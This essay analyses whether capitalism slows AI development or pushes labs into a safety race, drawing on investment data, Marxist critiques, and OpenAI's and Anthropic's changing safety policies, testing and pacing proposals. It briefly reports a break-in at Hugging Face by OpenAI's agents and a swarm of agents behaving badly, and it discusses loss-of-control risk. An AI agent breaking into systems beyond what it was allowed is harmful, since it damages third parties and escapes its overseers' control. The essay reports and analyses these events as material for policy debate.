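Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, conclude that firms race towards easy projects of less value, and that a policy to correct this would have to take account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Those inventions are hard to observe, and so is neglected safety research, because a method that nobody tried to find leaves no record. The best substitute may be to see what researchers paid by AI companies choose to work on when someone else pays them.

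The combined view would be hard to defend if companies with close rivals regularly paid for expensive safety methods and gave them away. It would also be hard to defend if publicly owned laboratories with no rivals neglected the same research, because private ownership and competition could then hardly be the reason for the neglect. If AI companies developed the technology quickly, tested it carefully and put it to good use for people who couldn't pay much, both original diagnoses would be wrong.

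## Do investment and products show AI being held back?

In 2026, companies invested heavily in AI and got substantial improvements in return. If capitalism were holding back AI's development, we would expect them to invest little, or to get little improvement from heavy investment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion in capital investments between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. By October, all four planned to spend more over the year than they had planned in January.

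| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. That is already a larger share of the economy than spending in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s.

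Yet Furman estimates that the buildout has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. He counts only spending above the earlier trend. That extra spending reached 1.3% of GDP, but about a percentage point of it went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output rather than America's. The estimate is low mainly because of these imports, and it leaves out whatever businesses gain by using AI.

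Furman's figures for other investment give the brake diagnosis more support. Excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment, American private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on new factories fell by 22% in a year. The AI boom may be partly responsible, because it pushes up interest rates and makes other projects more expensive to finance. A socialist could fairly complain that profit is drawing money into one technology and away from the rest of the economy, but AI is not short of money.

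### Better than gadgets

Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its new model met the professional standard on 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent thirteen months earlier.

Progress in mathematics was at least as striking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding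 up research.

Williams and Srnicek complained in 2013 that little was improving except consumer gadgets. That complaint is clearly out of date, so the strong version of the brake diagnosis, that capitalism gives us too little technology, has lost its best evidence.

The claim of development fettering isn't quite refuted, because it compares capitalism with other systems, and another system might have developed AI faster still. Carollo and colleagues describe American AI development as dominated by a handful of companies, so there is no public laboratory of similar size to compare them with. A defender of the claim would have to explain how a public programme could have raised more money than these companies, or got more from the same money. The second is easier to believe, since rival laboratories keep their methods secret and must repeat one another's experiments, although some of their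 investors are paying for that secrecy.

### Who uses it, and for what?

The case for use fettering is stronger. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most American firms used it little or not at all. Furman said much the same in an interview with the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reported by 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"). He said some firms have become less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI and have gained little from it so far. Most haven't applied it on any significant scale, he said, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. He added that even if the models never improved again, we would be using only a small part of what they can do.

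This resembles G. A. Cohen's complaint about computers, but it may be only a delay. A public hospital would also have to train its staff, reorganise its records and find out which tasks a model gets wrong. Private ownership probably adds to the delay, because a firm that discovers a good method has a reason to hide it from its rivals, who then have to discover it themselves.

If the gap is only a delay, it should shrink with time, whereas a fetter would make it last. So far it seems to be closing, at least among individuals. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. The fettering explanation would be more plausible if small firms and clinics were still hardly using AI years after large companies had mastered it.

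The companies don't publish how much of their computing goes to advertising, entertainment and chat, and how much to science and medicine, though these figures would also help answer the question. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half.

Google and Meta use some of the remaining AI chips to decide which posts and adverts to show each person, and both credit AI with recent growth in their advertising businesses. Epoch AI thinks these systems use a lot of computing power and make a lot of money. But cloud customers and smaller developers use AI chips too, so we can't assume that all computing outside the leading laboratories is for advertising. Chat services are also hard to classify, because the same one may help one person choose a film and another understand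 a biopsy result.

Advertising is the clearest case of private ownership directing AI towards a poor use. A publicly funded video service would still need to recommend videos, but it would have no reason to keep people watching to sell more advertising. In Links, Pröbsting similarly complains that companies put money into ever-faster smartphones while poorer countries lack technologies that would improve people's lives.

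But the chips wouldn't necessarily go to medicine if the adverts stopped. Google's advertising also helps to pay for Google DeepMind, which gave biologists free access to AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists also use AI more than people in most other occupations do, according to *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT.

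Much of that use is fairly ordinary. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages. Scientists in every country and century have had to read and write a great deal, so this doesn't necessarily mean that a powerful machine is being wasted.

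### Closed models and scarce chips

The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so customers can pay to use them but can't copy them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use also forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they get.

Companies have other reasons to keep a model closed, including safety, but to the extent that a ban protects revenue, private ownership causes it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on a South African Marxist website, Daniel Morley (2025) compares such restrictions to what happened to recorded music. The internet let anyone copy a song for free, so the industry got file-sharing criminalised and then charged a monthly fee for access.

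The comparison is limited because a song costs almost nothing to play, while a large AI model costs a lot to run. Anyone can already download an open model, yet Carollo and colleagues cite surveys from 2026 in which fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI, and fewer than 6% of businesses, used open models. Two possible reasons are that the best models are closed and that most people would rather not run a model themselves. Open models have recently gained ground among heavy users, who have the most to save.

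Closed models have not kept prices high either. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. A company can charge a high price for its newest model only for a short time.

Scarce hardware is probably a bigger obstacle. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) says that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory chip, limits how many AI processors manufacturers can make. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Capacity is still growing quickly, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the amount added each quarter doubles every nine months.

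Any economic system would run short of chips if demand rose this fast, but the system affects who goes without. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, found that AI companies' demand had pushed up component prices and that consumers were starting to pay more for electronics. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the research firm IDC expected manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones costing under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

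A planner would also have to choose between data centres and phones, but could consider how much a first phone matters to someone who has never had one. In a market, that person's influence on the choice depends only on how much money they have.

Voters are an obstacle too. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, list places that have temporarily halted the building of data centres, from San Francisco to the whole of Thailand, because of worries about land, electricity and local opposition. Private ownership didn't impose those limits, although people might object less if they owned a share of the proceeds. If social ownership gave residents more say, the country might well build fewer data centres. (Governments also limit where companies can sell their chips, for reasons of national rivalry.)

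### More ideas than anyone can test

The best-documented bottleneck is in science. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall adds that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's work. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking has about five and a quarter hours left.

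The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted people who already used AI a lot, and many of the study's researchers work for Google. But Google sells AI, so it has little reason to invent a bottleneck that its product can't remove.

A laboratory that can test only four ideas a month will still test four if AI raises its supply of ideas from five to fifty. It gains only if the AI also helps it choose better ideas to test.

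Most of this has nothing to do with who owns the AI. A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes, but a biologist has to make a protein and try it in a living system, and public ownership would not make lab animals grow faster. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

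Money does matter, though. Zou also said that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive, and one per cent of what the four technology companies planned to spend in 2026 would be more than $7 billion. Owners invest in data centres because they can sell computing by the hour, but they can't easily sell an experiment whose result anyone may use. That fits the combined view, in which companies neglect work whose benefits they can't keep. But governments already pay for a lot of science and could buy more laboratory equipment without owning any AI companies.

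### Is AI too advanced for capitalism?

Morley gives the most traditional Marxist account of AI as a technology held back by capitalism, calling it and the internet "too advanced for capitalism to properly utilise". Morley argues that profit comes from workers' labour, so a technology that needs hardly any labour leaves little to profit from. In this account, owners must either restrict the technology artificially or use it to squeeze the workers who remain.

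Morley also says capitalism's fetters explain why "investment and productivity gains are so chronically low". The claim about low investment is out of date. Furman finds that American business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982.

The productivity half of Morley's claim has held up better. Furman sees signs that AI is raising productivity but calls them "debatable and not large", and Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI. We would expect this if capitalism were wasting the technology, but also if businesses were still learning to use it. Furman told Yicai that annual productivity growth might rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%. If it did, Morley's claim would be hard to defend in its present form.

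Morley thinks AI should be used to plan the economy, with elected committees in charge. His own example of capitalist waste is a reason for caution. During the pandemic, Amazon's forecasting software projected that a surge in orders would last and recommended billions of dollars' worth of extra warehouse space, which the company later didn't need. Morley blames monopoly and the pursuit of profit, but a public planner relying on the same software could have made the same mistake, and on a larger scale if it ran every warehouse in the country.

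His evidence about how employers use AI is better. In 2018 Amazon obtained patents for a wristband that would track warehouse workers' hands and guide them towards the right item. Workers who owned their warehouse seem unlikely to vote to wear it.

### Is the boom heading for a crash?

Other Marxists think there is too much investment in AI. *Overaccumulation* means that owners have built up more capital than they can invest at a normal profit. Scott Timcke (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* that owners have put this excess capital into AI because they have nowhere better to invest it, and that the boom is a response to a crisis in capitalism but does not cure it.

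Part of the argument comes from Marx's theory of the falling rate of profit. Let c be what owners spend on machines and materials, v what they spend on wages, and s the surplus that workers produce beyond their wages. Then

rate of profit = s ÷ (c + v)

If machines and materials cost £100, wages cost £100 and the surplus is £100, the rate of profit is 50%. If owners compete by spending £300 on machines and materials while wages and surplus stay the same, the rate falls to 25%. Timcke sees AI companies as an extreme case of this because they spend far more on chips and buildings than on wages.

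The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how the other terms change. Marx accepted that cheaper machines work against the fall in the rate of profit, and AI is getting cheaper very quickly. Timcke also calls this fall a tendency rather than a fixed law. The theory concerns the economy as a whole, so individual AI companies could still be very profitable.

Timcke's more practical worry is that the companies won't sell enough to recover what they have spent. Paul Demarty shares this worry in *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing* (2025), writing that AI "in its current form is not profitable". He traces the hype to the years of near-zero interest rates, when investors with too much money got used to funding start-ups that made no profit. Rates rose in 2022, and ChatGPT soon gave those investors something else to invest in.

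Sales have grown a lot since then. Timcke reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or nearly $12 billion a quarter. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's third-quarter bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. At that rate, about $2 billion a quarter would be left for salaries and everything else. But investors valued the company at about $965 billion, roughly twenty times its annual sales, so they were counting on far more growth.

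Demand for computing also exceeds supply for now. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. But AI companies are among the biggest buyers of computing and pay for it partly with investors' money, so some of that demand would disappear if investors lost confidence.

Wachter and Wachter conclude in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. In their model, spending on this scale implies a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The seven largest technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value on 23 July 2026, the day Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that it had spent more cash than it brought in.

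A crash is therefore a serious possibility, though it might do less damage than Marxists expect. Using the Federal Reserve's model, Furman finds that an end to the data-centre boom and the loss of the AI stock gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would not be a recession. But in the model a bust is roughly a boom in reverse, so the estimate could leave out the effects of a panic among lenders.

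Even a bad crash would show only that investors had built too much AI too soon, not that capitalism had held back its development. What happened to the data centres afterwards would be a better test of use fettering. If owners switched off working data centres while hospitals and universities still wanted computing, capitalism would be wasting a technology it already had. But if bankrupt owners sold the machines cheaply to hospitals, the crash would have spread the technology more widely, at the investors' expense.

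### Is it mostly hype?

Timcke says that nobody disputes that AI is technologically impressive, but some people on the left, such as Costello, do.

Luccioni and LaCroix give a more careful version of this view. They argue that the term covers so many different things, from chatbots to imagined superintelligences, that it doesn't refer to any one technology. They also think that talk of catastrophe advertises the companies' products, even when it comes from critics, because saying that a product could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power".

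AI companies benefit from sounding powerful, so it helps to have evidence that doesn't depend on their word. In November 2026, the Xena Project reported that about 45% of the papers OpenAI posted in October came with proofs that a computer can check. Marketing can't make a proof checker accept a false theorem. The Remote Labor Index is less exact, since people judge the results. But a system that meets a professional standard on 41.3% of the projects is far more than a clever form of autocomplete, even though it still fails on most of them.

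The marketing argument also doesn't show whether the warnings are true. A tobacco company might sell more cigarettes by calling them dangerously strong, but the cigarettes would still be dangerous. Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that some of the field's most respected researchers have also issued warnings, and many of those researchers don't sell chatbots.

Their point about the word is still useful, because the Remote Labor Index and the new proofs are evidence about language models and the agents built on them. We can't use them to judge whether a camera system can assess a warehouse worker fairly, or whether an advertising system benefits anyone.

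## Do the laboratories' safety decisions show a reckless race?

According to the race diagnosis, laboratories take more risks because they fear one another. Record spending and rapid progress can't prove this. The best place to check is the laboratories' own safety policies, where they wrote down in advance what would make them stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since revised their policies with competitors in mind.

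### How OpenAI came to need investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders. In its 2018 charter, it worried that AI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing and start helping if a careful project with similar values came close to building human-level AI first.

A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars on computers and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. This cap was generous, since it allowed a $10 million investment to return $1 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and made the business a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The non-profit kept control of the board and about a quarter of the shares.

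Anthropic has the same legal form, which gives directors some protection if they put safety first and shareholders object. But it doesn't oblige anyone to invest in the next funding round, so a laboratory that needs more money every year still has to keep investors interested.

OpenAI's history therefore fits the claim that competition draws idealistic founders into accumulation. But it doesn't show that anyone skipped a safety test, because a company can change its legal form and keep testing as before.

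### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's main safety policy is its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In April 2025, the company added a clause about competitors. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

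OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism anyway.

The clause makes some sense for misuse. If one company's model will help anyone to make a weapon, a second company's refusals do less good than they did before, because the people it refuses can use the first company's model instead.

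It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second uncontrollable system adds to the danger from the first. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would is 19%. OpenAI's third condition should therefore rule out weaker controls on its own systems, however careless its competitors are. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a product it wanted to sell met that condition.

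The clause allows OpenAI to relax its safety standards, though OpenAI may never do so. It does show that OpenAI expected a careless competitor to put pressure on those standards, and chose to leave itself room to relax them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a promise to pause. The first version, from 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

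Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had found that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable intelligence agencies, and that doing so would probably take government help.

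None of these is quite the same as competition. Even a company with no rivals would struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence agency. But under the old policy Anthropic would have had to respond by pausing, and competition makes a pause so unattractive. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

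In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it feared what its rivals might do, which is what "race dynamics" means.

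The argument is strongest for a company that is far behind, since its pause would hardly affect anyone else. It is weaker for a leader because, in Gan's model of three laboratories, when one slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less. A pause by a leading company would therefore do some good even if nobody promised to join it.

Anthropic also replaced the old promise with conditional ones that cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up.

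| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead and no competitor will catch up soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at the frontier has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
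| A close competitor is careless | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the others don't cover |

The first row closely resembles the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their example, a leader facing a desperate rival could take safety precautions only up to the size of its lead. Anthropic has in effect made that a policy by promising to wait as long as it is comfortably ahead. The last row, which matters most in a close race, contains no promise.

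A board member defended the change by saying that Anthropic no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast. But people bind themselves this way because they expect to be tempted to break free later. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, so dropping the promise because pausing might hurt gives up most of its value. Anthropic's best reply is that making no promise is better than making one it would be wrong to keep. Whether that reply is fair or just convenient depends on whether its rivals really would be much more reckless.

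The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought the change broke the company's commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that month that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers cited the dropped promise and accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week, but the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and presumably didn't all have the same objection. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised Elon Musk's AI company, which competes with Anthropic. These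 facts don't make the accusation untrue, since anyone can check it by comparing the 2023 policy with the present one.

### Has anyone cut the testing?

A company's safety policy may not match its practice, since a company with a weak policy could still test thoroughly. The clearest sign of recklessness would be a company testing less as its rivals drew closer.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. In one well-known report, the Financial Times said in April 2025 that some testers now had days to do what earlier testers had months for.

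We would expect this if the race diagnosis were right, but shorter tests aren't always worse. OpenAI was automating much of its testing at the time, and a computer can run in an afternoon tests that used to take a team several weeks. Automation helps least with dangers that nobody has thought of yet, since people usually need time to find them. To settle the matter, we would need to know how many serious faults OpenAI missed before and after the change, and whether it shortened the tests most when a competitor was about to release something, but no laboratory publishes this information.

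Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. It admitted that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Even if a company cuts no testing, when a careful study takes nine months and a new model comes out every four, the results always describe a model that the company has already replaced.

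In a lawsuit reported by the Los Angeles Times in November 2026, California alleges that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If so, the break-in would be a consequence of haste, but no court has yet ruled on the allegation.

### Models that stay inside

Companies hold some finished models back, so competition does not simply force them to release everything as soon as possible. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, and Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the companies had struggled to make these models safe enough for the public.

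The laboratories also limit access to some models. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is open to everyone. Organisations that work in those fields have to apply for the other version, Claude Mythos 5.2. However, companies do not choose every restriction themselves. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

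Withholding a model from sale is weaker evidence against the race diagnosis if the company still uses the model internally. A laboratory that lets its own engineers use the model to build the next one gives up some revenue but loses nothing in the race for capability. It may even gain, because its competitors can't study the model. Withholding the model protects the public from criminals who would have misused it, but not from the model itself. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

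A delay in training is better evidence of restraint because the company loses time in the race. Two such delays have been reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training its own models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and also pushed back its release schedule.

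These delays are real but small. A six-week delay would lengthen the 18-month race in Gan's model by about 8%, while the rule that best serves the laboratories' joint interest would lengthen it by 51 months.

Many of the companies' employees think more is needed. Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and some wanted to stop training new models. People who talk to reporters in secret are probably more worried than their colleagues, and Mills doesn't say what share of the staff agrees with them. But the sources know the unreleased models better than any outsider, and those who own shares in their employer stand to lose money if it slows down.

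### Asking for a speed limit

The laboratories' staff had already signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. It had 1,134 signatories when it appeared, all employees of companies building advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one. A day later the total had passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

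The letter's signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, similarly placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", which a company can agree to without changing its plans for this year.

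In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come to slow down. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the break-in had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

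His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The second needed the government's help, he wrote, partly because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. (Competition law generally forbids rival firms to agree among themselves to hold back their products.)

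Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. The government was less keen. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". At the end of September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

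Amodei (2026) tried again on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which asked for a law requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. The law would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases. The wait is the most interesting proposal because it would apply to models that a company keeps to itself.

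Amodei still rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". But Amodei's proposals were received unenthusiastically outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

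### Do they want a rule or a moat?

According to the race diagnosis, these executives are like the Staffordshire potteries that petitioned for a law on working hours. Each executive would accept a slower pace if the others had to accept it too, but none will slow down much alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped.

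David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, doesn't believe it. In September he asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also told an interviewer that the fears were turning into a "panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks without needing anyone's permission, and it could presumably manage three months. But the longer it waits, the more customers and researchers it loses to companies that don't wait, and it can't legally arrange for all of them to wait together. So Sacks is right that the companies could do more alone than they have, but wrong if he thinks a law would add nothing.

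He also alleges regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb and small firms can't. If the new rules cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.04% of sales for Anthropic, which had annual revenue of about $47 billion by the middle of 2026, but half of sales for a start-up with revenue of $40 million.

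Sacks's charge would be much stronger if Amodei wanted the same rules for everyone, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that regulators try to spare smaller developers from unnecessary burdens. Exempting smaller developers would answer the charge, though it would leave a gap because people can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

A better version of the objection applies even if start-ups are exempt. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another, and a new law makes both wait 75 days before using each new model to build the next. Both lose 75 days, so the leader is still three months ahead. A delay imposed equally on all laboratories protects whichever one is ahead when it begins. Amodei said openly that coordinated pacing would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

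Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar argument from the opposite side to Sacks. Karpf wants tougher regulation and accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. They would require other companies to do what Anthropic already does. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. By late November Anthropic had done so.

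Karpf's best point is that the evaluators may not stay independent of Anthropic. The company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who sits beside its engineers on a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join them. If the evaluator earns as much as the engineers, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Banks also have supervisors on their premises, but the government requires them and can impose severe fines. Karpf expects voluntary evaluators to be more like the accountants Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. This is a good reason to make evaluators public officials rather than to do without them.

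Both readings can be true, because someone can sincerely want a rule and still prefer the version that suits his company, but they lead to different predictions. A company that only wants protection should resist rules that burden it more than its rivals, such as stricter liability for the leading models or a duty to share its safety methods. A company that can't stop alone should accept a fair number of them. The first real evidence was mixed. Anthropic bound itself to outside evaluators before anyone else had to, but in October 2026, according to The Next Web, safety advocates judged a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress to be weaker than the main bill there.

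The race can also spread good safety practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few messages, he writes, those companies take more interest in those practices. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one.

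But companies can copy weaker promises as easily as stronger ones. In 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do, and in 2026 Anthropic did the same with its promise to pause.

### Why else would they hurry?

Executives may move fast for reasons other than money. The main alternatives are that they believe in AI's benefits, want to be the person who builds it, or don't trust anyone else to build it.

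Amodei says the first motive is his own. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who believes this will think that every month of delay leads to avoidable deaths.

But this belief is a poor reason to hurry for someone who also takes the danger seriously. Suppose advanced AI would prevent ten million deaths a year, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion of us. A slowdown that delayed AI by one year would save lives on average if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Amodei thinks slowing down would cut it by far more than that. His belief in the benefits explains why he works on AI at all, but something else must explain why his company doesn't slow down much further.

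Ambition is harder to measure. Lovely quotes a prediction Altman made months before he helped to found OpenAI, that AI would probably destroy the world but there would be some "great companies" first. Altman had no OpenAI investors to please then, though he may have been joking. But if ambition is the main cause, a new chief executive should be enough to slow a laboratory down.

Distrust of other developers is the most serious alternative to the profit motive as an explanation, because the two produce almost the same behaviour. Anthropic says that if it paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A charity with no shareholders could race just as hard for the same reason.

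Distrust of rivals and pressure to accumulate capital should lead a laboratory to act differently when its rival is trustworthy. A laboratory that hurries only because it distrusts the others should be content for a careful one to win, as OpenAI promised to be in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic now compete for the same customers, and neither has offered to step aside for the other. Either each thinks the other is careless, or distrust is not their only motive. A company that distrusts its rivals should also give its safety methods away, even the ones that win customers, because it wants its rivals' models to be safe. A company under pressure to accumulate would rather keep those methods and advertise them.

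If the need to raise money makes laboratories hurry, Google DeepMind should hurry less than laboratories that depend on outside investors, because it can draw on its parent company's advertising profits. This is a rough test, since Alphabet also has shareholders. Anthropic is a better test now that anyone can buy its shares. If it delays models less often than it did before, under the same leaders and with the same beliefs, shareholders are the most likely reason, provided that its rivals haven't also drawn closer.

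The stronger the competition, the less these motives matter. If pausing for a week would make a company fail, its founder's motives would make no difference. But Anthropic delayed training by six weeks, OpenAI held back a finished model, and both are still at the frontier. Competition evidently leaves their executives some room to be careful, but nobody yet knows how much, because neither company has tried to use all of it.

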